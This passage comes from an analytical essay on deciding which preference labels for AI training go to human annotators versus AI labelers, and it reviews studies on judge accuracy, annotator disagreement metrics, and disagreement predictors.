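- 0, if c(Y¹) = 0 and c(Y²) = 1
- h, if both responses pass or both fail

The first two lines cover the part of the label that can be checked, and the third covers the rest. Both Fibonacci functions pass, so their whole label comes from h. Three votes give a rough estimate of one third for version B.

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a procedure of this kind at Tencent for mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. An AI labeler first compared each response's final answer with a known correct answer. The researchers then ranked every correct response above every wrong one and treated pairs of wrong responses as ties, which had no effect on training. Finally, the labeler compared the correct responses with each other on the quality of their reasoning.

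Each prompt has nine responses, which make 36 possible pairs. If six of the nine are correct, the answer check settles 18 pairs, the 3 pairs of wrong responses are dropped, and the 15 pairs of correct responses remain for the last step. If eight are correct, the check settles 8 pairs and 28 remain. As with unit tests, more pairs stay undecided when the model is better.

In *HRLAIF*, the AI labeler also judged the remainder. A developer who divides labeling between people and models could instead send that part to human annotators, at least for the qualities on which people often disagree. Routing would also be more precise, because the router could send part of a label instead of a whole prompt.

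The rule always puts correctness first. This seems right for code that someone will run, but a student might learn more from a well-explained function with a small bug than from a working one that is impossible to follow. Ranking the working function first is still a decision about priorities, though most people would probably accept it.

Developers also have to decide which checks count. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) puts correctness, security and "code smell" (signs of deeper structural problems in a program) among the preferences with a verifiable best answer, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness among those without one. Anyone can time a program or count its lines, but these measurements don't show how much speed matters when the faster program is harder to read.

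The placement of code smell is more debatable. The paper's description of it mentions readability, which Mokhova and colleagues call subjective and dependent on experience. An organisation can move a quality from one list to the other by adopting a style guide. If a company requires a comment on every function, a program can check for one. A general-purpose assistant has no such rule because it serves people with many style guides, or none.

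### How well AI labelers judge each part

AI labelers do not always do well on objective prompts. Li, Xiao and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo as their labeler and had human evaluators check 500 pairs of responses from each of the main categories. The labeler chose the right winner on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. The check excluded ties, so random guessing would score 50%. The labeler did worst on the categories with the clearest right answers, and the researchers found that it tended to reward detailed and attractive responses over correct ones.

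After the assistant was trained on these labels, human evaluators chose its responses more often in direct comparisons, but the share of responses they considered satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. With the three-stage procedure, accuracy rose to 82% on multiple-choice questions and 80% on mathematics, and the share of satisfactory responses rose by 2.1 points. The new procedure cost ¥0.35 per prompt, up from ¥0.32.

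A current model would surely do much better on these prompts than gpt-3.5-turbo, but the researchers' fix still matters because they used an answer key instead of sending the prompts to people. For the checkable part of a label, a test suite or a reference answer is often a better source than a human or model judge.

*JudgeProfile* helps explain what happens in the remainder. In *JudgeProfile*, researchers at Meta and three universities separated how a judge compares two responses on particular qualities from how much each quality counts towards its verdict. They took 50,013 preference pairs from 17 public sources. For each pair, they asked 21 language models for an overall winner and for a comparison on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. They then fitted a weight for each attribute:

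P(judge picks A) = logistic(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d₁ indicates which response the judge found to have more of the first attribute, w₁ is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. The weights describe the judge's choices and need not match the model's internal processes.

In one pair about home workouts, all 19 judges compared found response B more specific, and the 18 who gave consistent answers found response A more insightful. Yet 8 judges preferred one response overall and 11 preferred the other. Suppose an attribute counts as 1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. A judge who gives insight a weight of 1.0 and specificity a weight of 0.6 would pick A with probability logistic(1.0 − 0.6), or 60%. If the weights were swapped, the probability would be 40%, although the judge would still find A more insightful and B more specific.

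When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two models whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses. The fitted weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who chooses an AI labeler is therefore also choosing a set of priorities, even for prompts that look objective.

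People showed a similar pattern in a much smaller study. Seven raters judged 23 cases and agreed on 92% of the attribute comparisons but only 62% of the winners. The researchers chose most of these cases because models had disagreed about them, so the 62% figure doesn't show how often people disagree in general.

The AI judges' agreement on attributes was high on average, but lower for factual accuracy and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. One would expect judges to agree more on facts than on most other qualities, because facts have an external standard.

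Some of this is a selection effect. The figures cover only cases in which two judges chose different winners, and accuracy was among the attributes that weighed most in their choices. If every judge simply picked the response it considered more accurate, two judges with different winners would always disagree about accuracy. So 64.2% doesn't measure how often AI judges get facts right, but it does suggest that when AI labelers split on a factual prompt, a developer should check the facts before treating the split as a matter of taste.

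*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which compares five AI judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, seems at first to point the other way. For "task quality", which covers requirements that a rater can verify, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people (0.474). The judges reached only 58% of the human correlation for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). They came much closer to the human level of agreement where the rubric had a checkable answer.

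The result rests on a single checkable rubric, and even there the human raters agreed only moderately. The researchers also show that correlating each judge with the average of three people raised the judges' score on task quality to 0.519, apparently above the human level of 0.474. This comparison is misleading because an average is less noisy than one person's rating, so the judges had an easier target than the people did. Any claim that an AI labeler agrees with people better than they agree with each other needs to be checked for this mismatch.

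The two results are easier to reconcile given that the hallucination rubric is among the subjective ones. A judge can often tell from the text whether an answer meets a stated requirement, but spotting a false statement in a fluent answer takes knowledge of the subject, and human raters disagreed there too. "Factual" therefore covers both easy and hard checks, and the AI judges closely matched people only on the easy ones. This doesn't explain the low figure for final answers in *JudgeProfile*, which is probably due more to the selection effect.

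Recent work on code shows that AI labelers struggle to predict which of two suggestions a developer will choose. Mittal and colleagues tested 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the suggestions. The best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice 56% of the time for edits, 67% for chats and 68% for autocompletions. In chats, the judges favoured longer explanations than the developers did. In autocompletion, they gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to its clarity. Human annotators didn't always match the developer either, so some of the mismatch probably arises because outside judges lack information the developer had.

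Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models which kind of code they would choose, first from a description and then from the programs themselves. Many models chose the description with more comments and then the program with fewer, or the reverse. Qwen3-8B gave matching answers 90% of the time, but it was choosing by position. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never chose the same program again, so its matching answers weren't evidence of a preference about code.

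*JudgeProfile* also suggests a cheaper remedy than collecting human labels for everything. The researchers kept each model's attribute judgments and refitted only the weights, using reference labels from each dataset. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and 256 labels per source were enough for much of the gain. A developer could do the same with a few hundred human votes on coding prompts. However, the method gives one set of weights per dataset, so people with different priorities would need separate sets.

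### Individual taste and group differences

Whether a disagreement follows group lines affects how a developer should choose annotators. Suppose that 80% of beginners and 30% of experienced programmers prefer heavily commented code. If 90% of the annotators are experienced and the rest are beginners, only 35% of the votes go to the commented version. But if 60% of the assistant's users are beginners, 60% of users prefer that version. The majority label then contradicts what most users prefer, and more votes from the same pool won't correct it. If taste in comments were unrelated to experience, any large pool would give about the right share.

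The largest recent measurement of group differences comes from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models, and picked a winner or called a tie. The researchers ranked the models separately for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation.

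Model rankings varied most with age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a small change in preference could move a model several places.

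These differences are relevant to factual prompts because 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. However, the researchers didn't publish separate rankings for those requests, and people of different ages may have asked about different things. The rankings also wouldn't distinguish a preference for a friendlier tone from a preference for different content.

HUMAINE provides almost no evidence about code. Only 2.4% of its conversations were technical assistance, or fewer than 600 if each conversation produced the standard five ratings. That averages one or two conversations for each of the 378 possible pairings of models. The sampling also did not account for participants' education or expertise.

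No published study appears to compare coding preferences across countries, age groups or native languages, so it is unknown whether, for example, programmers in Lagos and Berlin want different comments in their code. Mokhova and colleagues had only trained programmers judge their pairs, so their data can show differences among experts but not between experts and beginners. The disagreement over Schrödinger's cat suggests that expertise matters, but that prompt wasn't about code.

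Some related studies measure how models' answers change with the description of the user, which doesn't fill this gap. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave two models programming problems together with descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience. Adding these descriptions lowered the share of problems Gemini 2.5 Pro solved by 1.5 percentage points on average. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for facts on 15 topics while varying the description of the person asking, and measured how similar the answers were.

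Both show how models change their output when given information about a user. Neither measured which response real members of those groups preferred. If a model writes simpler code for a user described as a junior developer, that may reflect a stereotype in its training data, so it isn't evidence of what junior developers want.

### Factual questions with more than one history

Group differences are easier to see in factual questions about history. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) compared how different language editions of Wikipedia describe three events in Romanian history. For the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Wallachia (now part of Romania) and Hungary, they collected 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles. Only two appeared in more than one edition.

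A language model labeled the position that each citation supported, and human annotators checked many of the labels, with substantial agreement. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian account and 2% the Hungarian one. The Hungarian article was roughly balanced, with 23% supporting the Romanian account and 25% the Hungarian one. Some of the separation is innocent, because editors tend to cite books in their own language, but readers of different editions still end up with different evidence.

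Suppose the prompt is "What happened at the Battle of Posada?" and one response describes a heroic defence while the other describes a treacherous trap. A router would probably class the prompt as factual. An annotator who checks the responses against the Romanian Wikipedia article might choose the first, while one who relies on Hungarian sources might choose the second. This is a plausible prediction, not a measured result. Creanga and colleagues studied what Wikipedia editors wrote, not how people choose between responses, and those editors are a small, self-selected group.

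Creanga and colleagues distinguish disagreements over interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from contradictions over facts, such as the number of casualties. This resembles the split between the remainder and the checkable part of a label. For many old battles, though, one source may report 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, with no surviving record to show which is right. An annotator's answer may then depend on which national tradition they trust, as with the disputed territory. A router therefore has to determine whether the answer has an accepted source, which the prompt's wording won't always reveal.

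## Predicting annotator disagreement from the text

Developers can measure how much annotators disagreed about texts that several of them have already judged, then train a model to predict that disagreement from the text. A router could run the model on new prompts and send those with high predicted disagreement to people, though a prompt's wording won't always reveal whether people will disagree about the answer. Researchers have often tested this approach on offensive language, because datasets with several ratings per text already exist.

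### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose annotators rate a comment 0 for not offensive, 1 for maybe offensive or 2 for offensive. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, measured disagreement as the share of annotators outside the majority:

share outside the majority = 1 − P_majority

Disagreement is 1 − P_majority, where P_majority is the share of annotators who chose the most common rating. For the ratings 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, P_majority is 0.6, so the disagreement is 0.4. The measure also works for labels without an order, such as a choice between response A and response B, but on a rating scale it ignores how far apart the ratings are. The ratings 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 also give 0.4, although 1 ("maybe offensive") is closer to 0 ("not offensive") than 2 ("offensive") is.

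Variance takes distance into account. With N annotators:

variance = sum of (rating − mean rating)² / (N − 1)

The ratings 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 have a variance of 1.2, and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 have a variance of 0.3. But a wide spread can come from two opposed camps or from ratings scattered over the whole scale, and variance doesn't separate the two. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, therefore proposed an opposition index that is high only when annotators gather at both ends of the scale:

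opposition index = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of low, middle and high ratings. The index is 0 unless there are both low and high ratings, and every middle rating lowers it.

| Ratings | Share outside the majority | Variance | Opposition index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
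| 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings in the top row are for a real comment, an April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump and fake news. Three annotators found it offensive and three didn't. The ratings 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 are for a comment criticising men who use insulting names for their girlfriends. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some annotators marked it offensive because it quotes the insults. So a high index doesn't prove a conflict of values, since some of these annotators may have reacted to the words and misunderstood the comment. One careless annotator out of five is also enough to raise the index from 0 to 0.4.

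The index can be adapted to preference pairs by counting a preference for A as low, a tie as middle and a preference for B as high. A 2–2 split among four annotators would then score 1, and a 3–1 split would score 0.5. Slight preferences would count as much as strong ones, just as Zhang and Çöltekin group ratings of 0 and 1 as low and 3 and 4 as high on a five-point scale. *Diverging Preferences* uses a stricter rule for slight preferences.

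All three measures are unreliable when few people rate each item. If a population is split exactly in half over a text, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree 25% of the time, and four will 12.5% of the time. So even a model that predicted the true split exactly would not match the measured disagreement perfectly, which limits how high the scores below could go.

### Tests on offensive, hateful and toxic text

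Zhang and Çöltekin tested whether a model could predict variance and opposition from the text alone. They used about 35,800 social media posts with roughly four offensiveness ratings each, 5,990 texts with about 11 hate speech ratings each, and 106,000 comments that mostly had five toxicity ratings. They used a small pretrained model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained several versions of a network on these embeddings. One version predicted the variance directly. Others predicted what share of annotators would choose each rating, and the researchers calculated the variance from those shares. They also trained a baseline on ratings reduced to yes or no, so it learned how the annotators split but not how far apart their ratings were.

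They compared the predicted and measured variances by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.39 for offensive language, 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech and 0.29 to 0.31 for toxicity. The baseline was at or near the bottom of the range for offensive language and toxicity, and in the middle for hate speech, so training on the full distribution of ratings did little to improve the ranking. A plausible reason is that the yes/no split already contains most of the information about how divided the annotators were.

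A predictor with a correlation of this size would be a weak router. Suppose that predicted and measured disagreement both follow a bell curve and have a rank correlation of 0.4. If a developer sent people the quarter of texts with the highest predicted disagreement, those texts would include about 44% of the quarter with the most measured disagreement, compared with 25% if the developer chose texts at random.

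Some of the scores overstate how well the models predict disagreement. The researchers also measured how well the models detected whether a text had any disagreement, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that had disagreement with the share of texts with disagreement that were flagged. On toxicity, the models reached 0.92. But about 85% of those texts had some disagreement, so flagging every text would also score 0.92.

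The models had more trouble with the opposition index. They separated texts with no opposition from texts with moderate opposition, but when the true index approached 1, their predictions stayed around 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin give three possible reasons. Strongly polarised texts are rare, so the models had few to learn from. Some high values result from a few unusual votes, which a model can't learn to predict. Finally, part of the disagreement may come from the annotators' ideology, experience or reading of the guidelines, none of which appears in the text.

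A router can still work if the model underestimates disagreement. If a model gave 0.4 to every text with a true index of 1 and 0.2 to every text with a true index of 0.5, the developer could set the cutoff at 0.3 and catch all the polarised texts. However, the predictions for moderate and strong disagreement overlap, so lowering the cutoff would catch more polarised texts but also send people many texts that hardly divide anyone.

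### Adding information about the annotators

If some disagreement depends on who the annotators are, a model might predict it better with information about them. Two studies from 2023 tested this with older language models. Wan and colleagues trained a model on five datasets to predict the share of annotators outside the majority. Given only the text, the model had an F1 score of 0.66 on social media posts from the offensive language dataset that Zhang and Çöltekin later used, but only 0.12 on the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

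Two of the datasets recorded the annotators' demographics. When the researchers added a list of all its annotators' characteristics to each social media post, the score stayed at about 0.65. When they paired the post with one annotator at a time, the score rose to 0.86. But each post then appeared three times, once per annotator, and the researchers acknowledge that this repetition may have acted as oversampling. On the other dataset, which covers everyday social norms, individual profiles did not improve the F1 score (0.51, against 0.52 for text alone), but they reduced the average squared error.

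Wan and colleagues then replaced the real annotators with 140 invented profiles, one for each combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. If the predicted disagreement barely changes across profiles, they attribute it to the text. If it changes a lot, the original figure may reflect who happened to rate the text. For example, real annotators had a disagreement of 0.5 over the statement "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family", but the average prediction across the invented profiles was 0.04.

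This is an inexpensive way to look for topics where the choice of annotators matters, but its results for invented profiles are predictions, not people's judgments. In the social media dataset, 82% of the annotators were white, so predictions for many other profiles are based on very few real judgments.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted each annotator's rating and then calculated the variance of the predicted ratings. They used the same toxicity data as Zhang and Çöltekin, in which annotators had described themselves and answered a short survey about their experiences online. The table shows the average error in predicting the variance.

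| Information given to the model | Average error in variance |
|---|---|
| Text only | 1.16 |
| Text and demographics | 1.01 |
| Text and survey answers | 1.00 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.78 |

The text-only model's typical error was about as large as the variance of the ratings 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, which is 1.2. Adding all the information about the annotators reduced the error by a third, but it was still large. The most useful single item was whether the annotator considered toxic posts a problem, followed by race. A model with only these two facts and the annotator's use of social media had an error of 1.02, about the same as a model with the full demographic description. An annotator's attitude to the subject may therefore be more informative than many standard demographic categories, and it is less intrusive to ask about.

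The improvement depends on knowing which five people rated a text, but a router runs before anyone has been assigned. A developer could run such a model on an imagined panel with the same mix of people as the assistant's users. But Fleisig and colleagues warn that modeling a group's opinions can't replace recruiting its members, and they suggest using the predictions to decide where to collect more judgments.

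Their work also shows that variance can miss a disagreement that matters. If a comment insults a small group, its few members in the annotator pool may find it offensive while almost everyone else doesn't, so the variance is low. The researchers therefore trained another model to identify the group that a text targets, and predicted ratings for annotators from that group. The group-identifying model named exactly the right groups for 58% of 100 test texts and was at least partly right for 81%.

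### Reward models that output a mean and a variance

Preference labels compare two responses, so a detector has to predict whether annotators will choose different winners. Reward models seem suited to this because they already read the prompt and the response, but a small gap between the two rewards mostly doesn't indicate that annotators are divided.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 votes, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores, predicted a helpfulness score for each response. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 points when the annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them called a tie, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A small gap is therefore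 a better sign of a tie than of a dispute. Training on every individual vote instead of merged labels did not fix the problem.

A single number per response can't distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the annotators love and the other half hate. The researchers therefore trained models that output a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. A large σ means that people are likely to value the response very differently. To train the model, they treat an annotator's preference as a random draw of the difference r_A − r_B, where each reward follows a bell curve with its own μ and σ. The size of the difference determines the label:

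- between −0.5 and 0.5: a tie
- from 0.5 to 1.5: a slight preference for A
- 1.5 or more: a significant preference for A

Negative differences work the same way for B. The model therefore predicts what share of annotators will choose each label, and training moves these shares towards the real ones. Training also accounts for people's tendency to rate similar responses similarly.

Ignoring the allowance for similarity, if two responses A and B have the same mean and both standard deviations are 0.25, the model predicts that about 84% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both standard deviations are 1, it predicts that only 28% will call a tie, while about 14% will significantly prefer A and another 14% will significantly prefer B. A standard reward model would give the two responses the same reward in both cases.

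To detect divergence, the researchers calculate a score for the pair:

divergence score = |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

The weight λ is tuned on separate data, and a low score indicates likely disagreement. With λ = 1, a pair whose means are 0.8 apart scores 0.4 if both standard deviations are 0.2, but −1.0 if both are 0.9, so the detector would flag the second pair.

They also trained a classification variant on HelpSteer2. For each response, this model predicts what share of annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the shares for 1 and 5. If it predicts that 30% will give a 1 and 30% a 5, the product is 0.09, compared with 0.03 for shares of 5% and 60%. Like the opposition index, the product is high when scores cluster at both ends of the scale.

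The researchers scored all the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen non-diverging one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Standard reward model, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Nemotron, a standard reward model with 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | not tested |
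| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classification variant | not tested | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model chose the annotators' preferred response as accurately as the standard model on both datasets. The classification variant was about two points less accurate than the standard model.

But the improvement on MultiPref is smaller than it looks. The standard detectors treat a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement, but on this dataset a large gap is the better sign, possibly because the responses in diverging pairs often differ conspicuously, as when one complies and the other refuses. Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.400 into 0.600. Nemotron's reversed score would nearly match the new method's 0.615, although a developer would need separate data to know that the reversal was right. On HelpSteer2, reversing the standard models' rankings would raise their scores to only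 about 0.52, so the new method's 0.648 is a clearer gain.

The sample is also small. If the positive cases on MultiPref are the 11% of pairs on which some annotators strongly preferred each side, the 500 test pairs contain about 55 of them, and the true AUROC could easily be 0.08 higher or lower. Even if 0.615 is accurate, it is a weak result. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a detector with this score would catch only about a third of the diverging pairs while wrongly flagging one agreed pair in five. The classification variant would catch about 38%.

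These models can't replace a router that uses only the prompt, because the divergence score needs both responses. A developer can still use the score to decide who labels the pair, and this requires no extra generation because every preference pair needs two responses anyway. But the score comes too late for the developer to use it to request responses from opposite sides of a dispute, and it may not flag a contested prompt if the two responses are similar.

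Zhang and colleagues scored prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by running the classification variant on responses from the benchmark's five top-ranked models and averaging the five results. They then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, the top 5% of the benchmark. In 21 cases, the responses divided over whether to comply or refuse, and in another 8 the request was underspecified, so at least 29 of the 50 flags had a recognisable cause. The researchers did not read the other 95% in the same way, so the test doesn't show how many divisive prompts the method missed, which is what a developer choosing an AI labeler most needs to know.

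### Asking language models how people will split

Training a detector requires thousands of items, each with several human judgments. Five judgments on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $65,000 at the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. Asking a general-purpose language model to predict how people will split would be much cheaper.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters predict annotator disagreement. They used data on hate speech and on emotions in online posts, as well as the HelpSteer2 dataset. The models received the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider how cultural or social context might lead people to judge differently. The researchers either asked a model what percentage of annotators would choose a label, or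 asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers.

Asking a model for a percentage predicted the variance of the human labels better than counting its repeated answers in 95% of the comparisons, but counting was usually better at predicting the majority's choice. A developer who takes the majority vote of many samples from an AI labeler, as Banerjee and colleagues did with 32 verdicts per pair, may therefore get a good majority label but a poor estimate of how divided people are.

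Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller reasoning models from the same series with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. On items where annotators were strongly divided, the reasoning models came closer to the true split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the two kinds of model were about equally good at predicting variance. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer did not reliably help.

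Asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in most comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the first approach. If so, the strongest models for objective prompts may be a poor choice for deciding which prompts are objective. But the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and current reasoning models may behave differently.

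Another approach is to have several models label the same text and measure how much they disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Thirteen models and three doctoral students classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies under the same written rules. The paper measured disagreement between the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that choose one label. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues built their measure of contention from the same quantity. It is 0 if all the models agree, about 0.26 if two of the 13 dissent and close to 0.5 if they divide evenly. In the seven studies on which the students agreed more often, it averaged 0.075 for texts that they labeled unanimously and 0.250 for texts that split them. In the other seven, the averages were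 0.085 and 0.239. The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided the students, even though nobody had trained them to predict disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review.

When the researchers rewrote the rules for one of the studies more precisely, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from unclear instructions, and the models may have been good at finding it because unclear rules confuse models and people alike. Disputes over values are harder to detect this way because several models can share an outlook, as in the examples from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful reason to send a pair to people, but it isn't safe to skip human labeling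 just because the models agree.

### How far the results carry over to assistant prompts

Ni and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they applied the same methods to several kinds of data. They trained two small language models to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label, and measured the correlation between predicted and human variance on 1,000 random items from each dataset. They also recorded the best result from a general-purpose model given no worked examples.

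| Data | Small models trained on human labels | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.43 and 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Negative emotion | 0.49 and 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Positive emotion | 0.28 and 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.25 and 0.29 | 0.18 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.23 |

On HelpSteer2, the trained models predicted which pairs annotators would disagree on no better than chance. The general-purpose models did better, and larger ones tended to do better than smaller ones, but a correlation of 0.23 is low. Worked examples improved predictions for hate speech but worsened them for HelpSteer2.

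One HelpSteer2 result seems to contradict this, but it doesn't show that the trained model learned anything about individual pairs. On a subset of strongly disputed pairs, one of the trained models was off from the true split by 0.094 on average, compared with 0.180 for the best general-purpose model. However, the researchers had selected pairs on which the minority's share was between a third and a half, so always predicting 50% would be off by exactly 0.1 on every 3–2 split and by at most 0.17 on any pair.

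The difference between the two kinds of data makes sense, because a hateful comment often contains the words that people disagree about, such as a slur or a joke about a particular group. In a preference pair, disagreement usually comes from a difference between the two responses, such as their length or format. Still, the classification variant that Zhang and colleagues trained could partly predict disagreement in HelpSteer2. It was larger than the two small models that Ni and colleagues trained, and it learned from the individual scores for each response.

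Results on offensive language are probably most relevant to prompts about harmful requests, prejudice and other sensitive subjects, where annotators also react to the content. Even there, annotators who agree about how offensive a question is may disagree about whether the assistant should answer it, and none of these studies directly tested whether the results carry over to such prompts. The results provide little evidence about requests for advice, explanations or code.

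The proposed router would need a predictor trained on assistant prompts alone, and none of these studies trained one. Zhang and colleagues came closest by averaging over five responses on WildBench. A developer who already has several votes per pair could build a prompt-only predictor by generating many pairs for each prompt, recording how often annotators disagree, and training on that rate. The votes would be expensive, and the rates would change with the model that writes the responses.

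A weak predictor is easier to justify for deciding how many people to ask than for deciding whether to ask anyone. Wan and colleagues suggest one or two annotators for texts with low predicted disagreement and five or more for texts with high predicted disagreement. Under that scheme, a text gets at least one human label even if the prediction is wrong. If a router uses the same prediction to choose an AI labeler, a pair wrongly predicted to have low disagreement gets no human label.

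## Topic lists and prompted classifiers

A developer who has no past votes can still sort new prompts by matching them against a list of sensitive topics or by asking a language model whether each one is subjective or controversial. Both methods are cheap and need no annotations. But a list or an instruction reflects what its writers expected people to disagree about, whereas a trained predictor at least reflects how some group of people voted.

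### Three filters and their wording

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* used a model to rate how much subjective judgment each conversation required, on a four-level scale. The aim was to keep only conversations in which Claude's values could affect the reply.

| Level | What it covers | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purely objective | Verifiable answers that are the same for any user | "Is this HTML markup valid?" |
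| 2. Mostly objective | Established knowledge that needs some adaptation | "Debug this function"; "How does this sorting algorithm work?" |
| 3. Mostly subjective | Answers that depend on individual circumstances | "Plan a 2-week Italy itinerary"; "How should we structure our microservices?" |
| 4. Purely subjective | Personal preferences and values | "Should I become a vegetarian?"; "What programming language should I learn first?" |

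The main test in the prompt is whether the response can "be verified against definitive standards". If it can, the conversation belongs at level 1 or 2, and otherwise at level 3 or 4. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which made up 44% of the main sample and about 43% of two other large samples, but 62% of 14,841 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, presumably because people brought different tasks to that model. A developer therefore can't assume that one product's share will hold for another.

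Six reviewers checked the filter on 90 conversations. It put 97.8% on the right side of the divide and gave 94.4% the right level. This was a fairly weak test because the reviewers checked the model's classifications and don't seem to have labeled the conversations blind, and nobody measured whether they agreed with each other. The filter also read whole conversations, not just prompts.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is the weakest point for a router. According to the prompt, the code for "Debug this function" must work, but there are multiple approaches. Annotators often disagree about which of two working programs is better. A developer could treat level 2 as a separate class and split its labels into a checkable part and the rest.

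The filter can also flag prompts that hardly anyone would call contested. In one example output, a user asks for shorter titles for online listings of artificial vegetables and fake desserts, and the filter classes the conversation as subjective. That is reasonable, since no title is verifiably the best, but a router built on this filter would pay several people to compare such titles.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* adapts the scale into a single question: "Does the assistant's reply require giving a subjective judgment?" The answer should be yes if the user invites opinion, preference, creative work, advice or another interpretation that depends on context. It should be no if the user wants a verifiable or factually correct response, such as a definition, calculation, technical explanation or factual information. In unclear cases, the model should decide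 by the type of answer that would best satisfy the user.

The shorter filter classifies technical explanations as objective. The four-level scale also puts them on the objective side, but with a comment that explaining the sorting algorithm takes "teaching judgment". The shorter filter has no such comment and would send a request to explain Schrödinger's cat straight to the AI labeler, even though annotators split over two good explanations. The microservices question is harder to classify because a reply would be both advice and a technical explanation.

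This wording did little harm in the original study, where losing some explanations only made the dataset smaller, but in a router the same error is a false negative.

They don't report checking this filter against human judgments, and they don't say what share of prompts it removed. They combined three preference datasets, one with about 100,000 entries, and ended up with 27,734 pairs, so at most about 28% of the entries survived. The filter may account for only part of the loss, because they also removed duplicate prompts and conversations in other languages.

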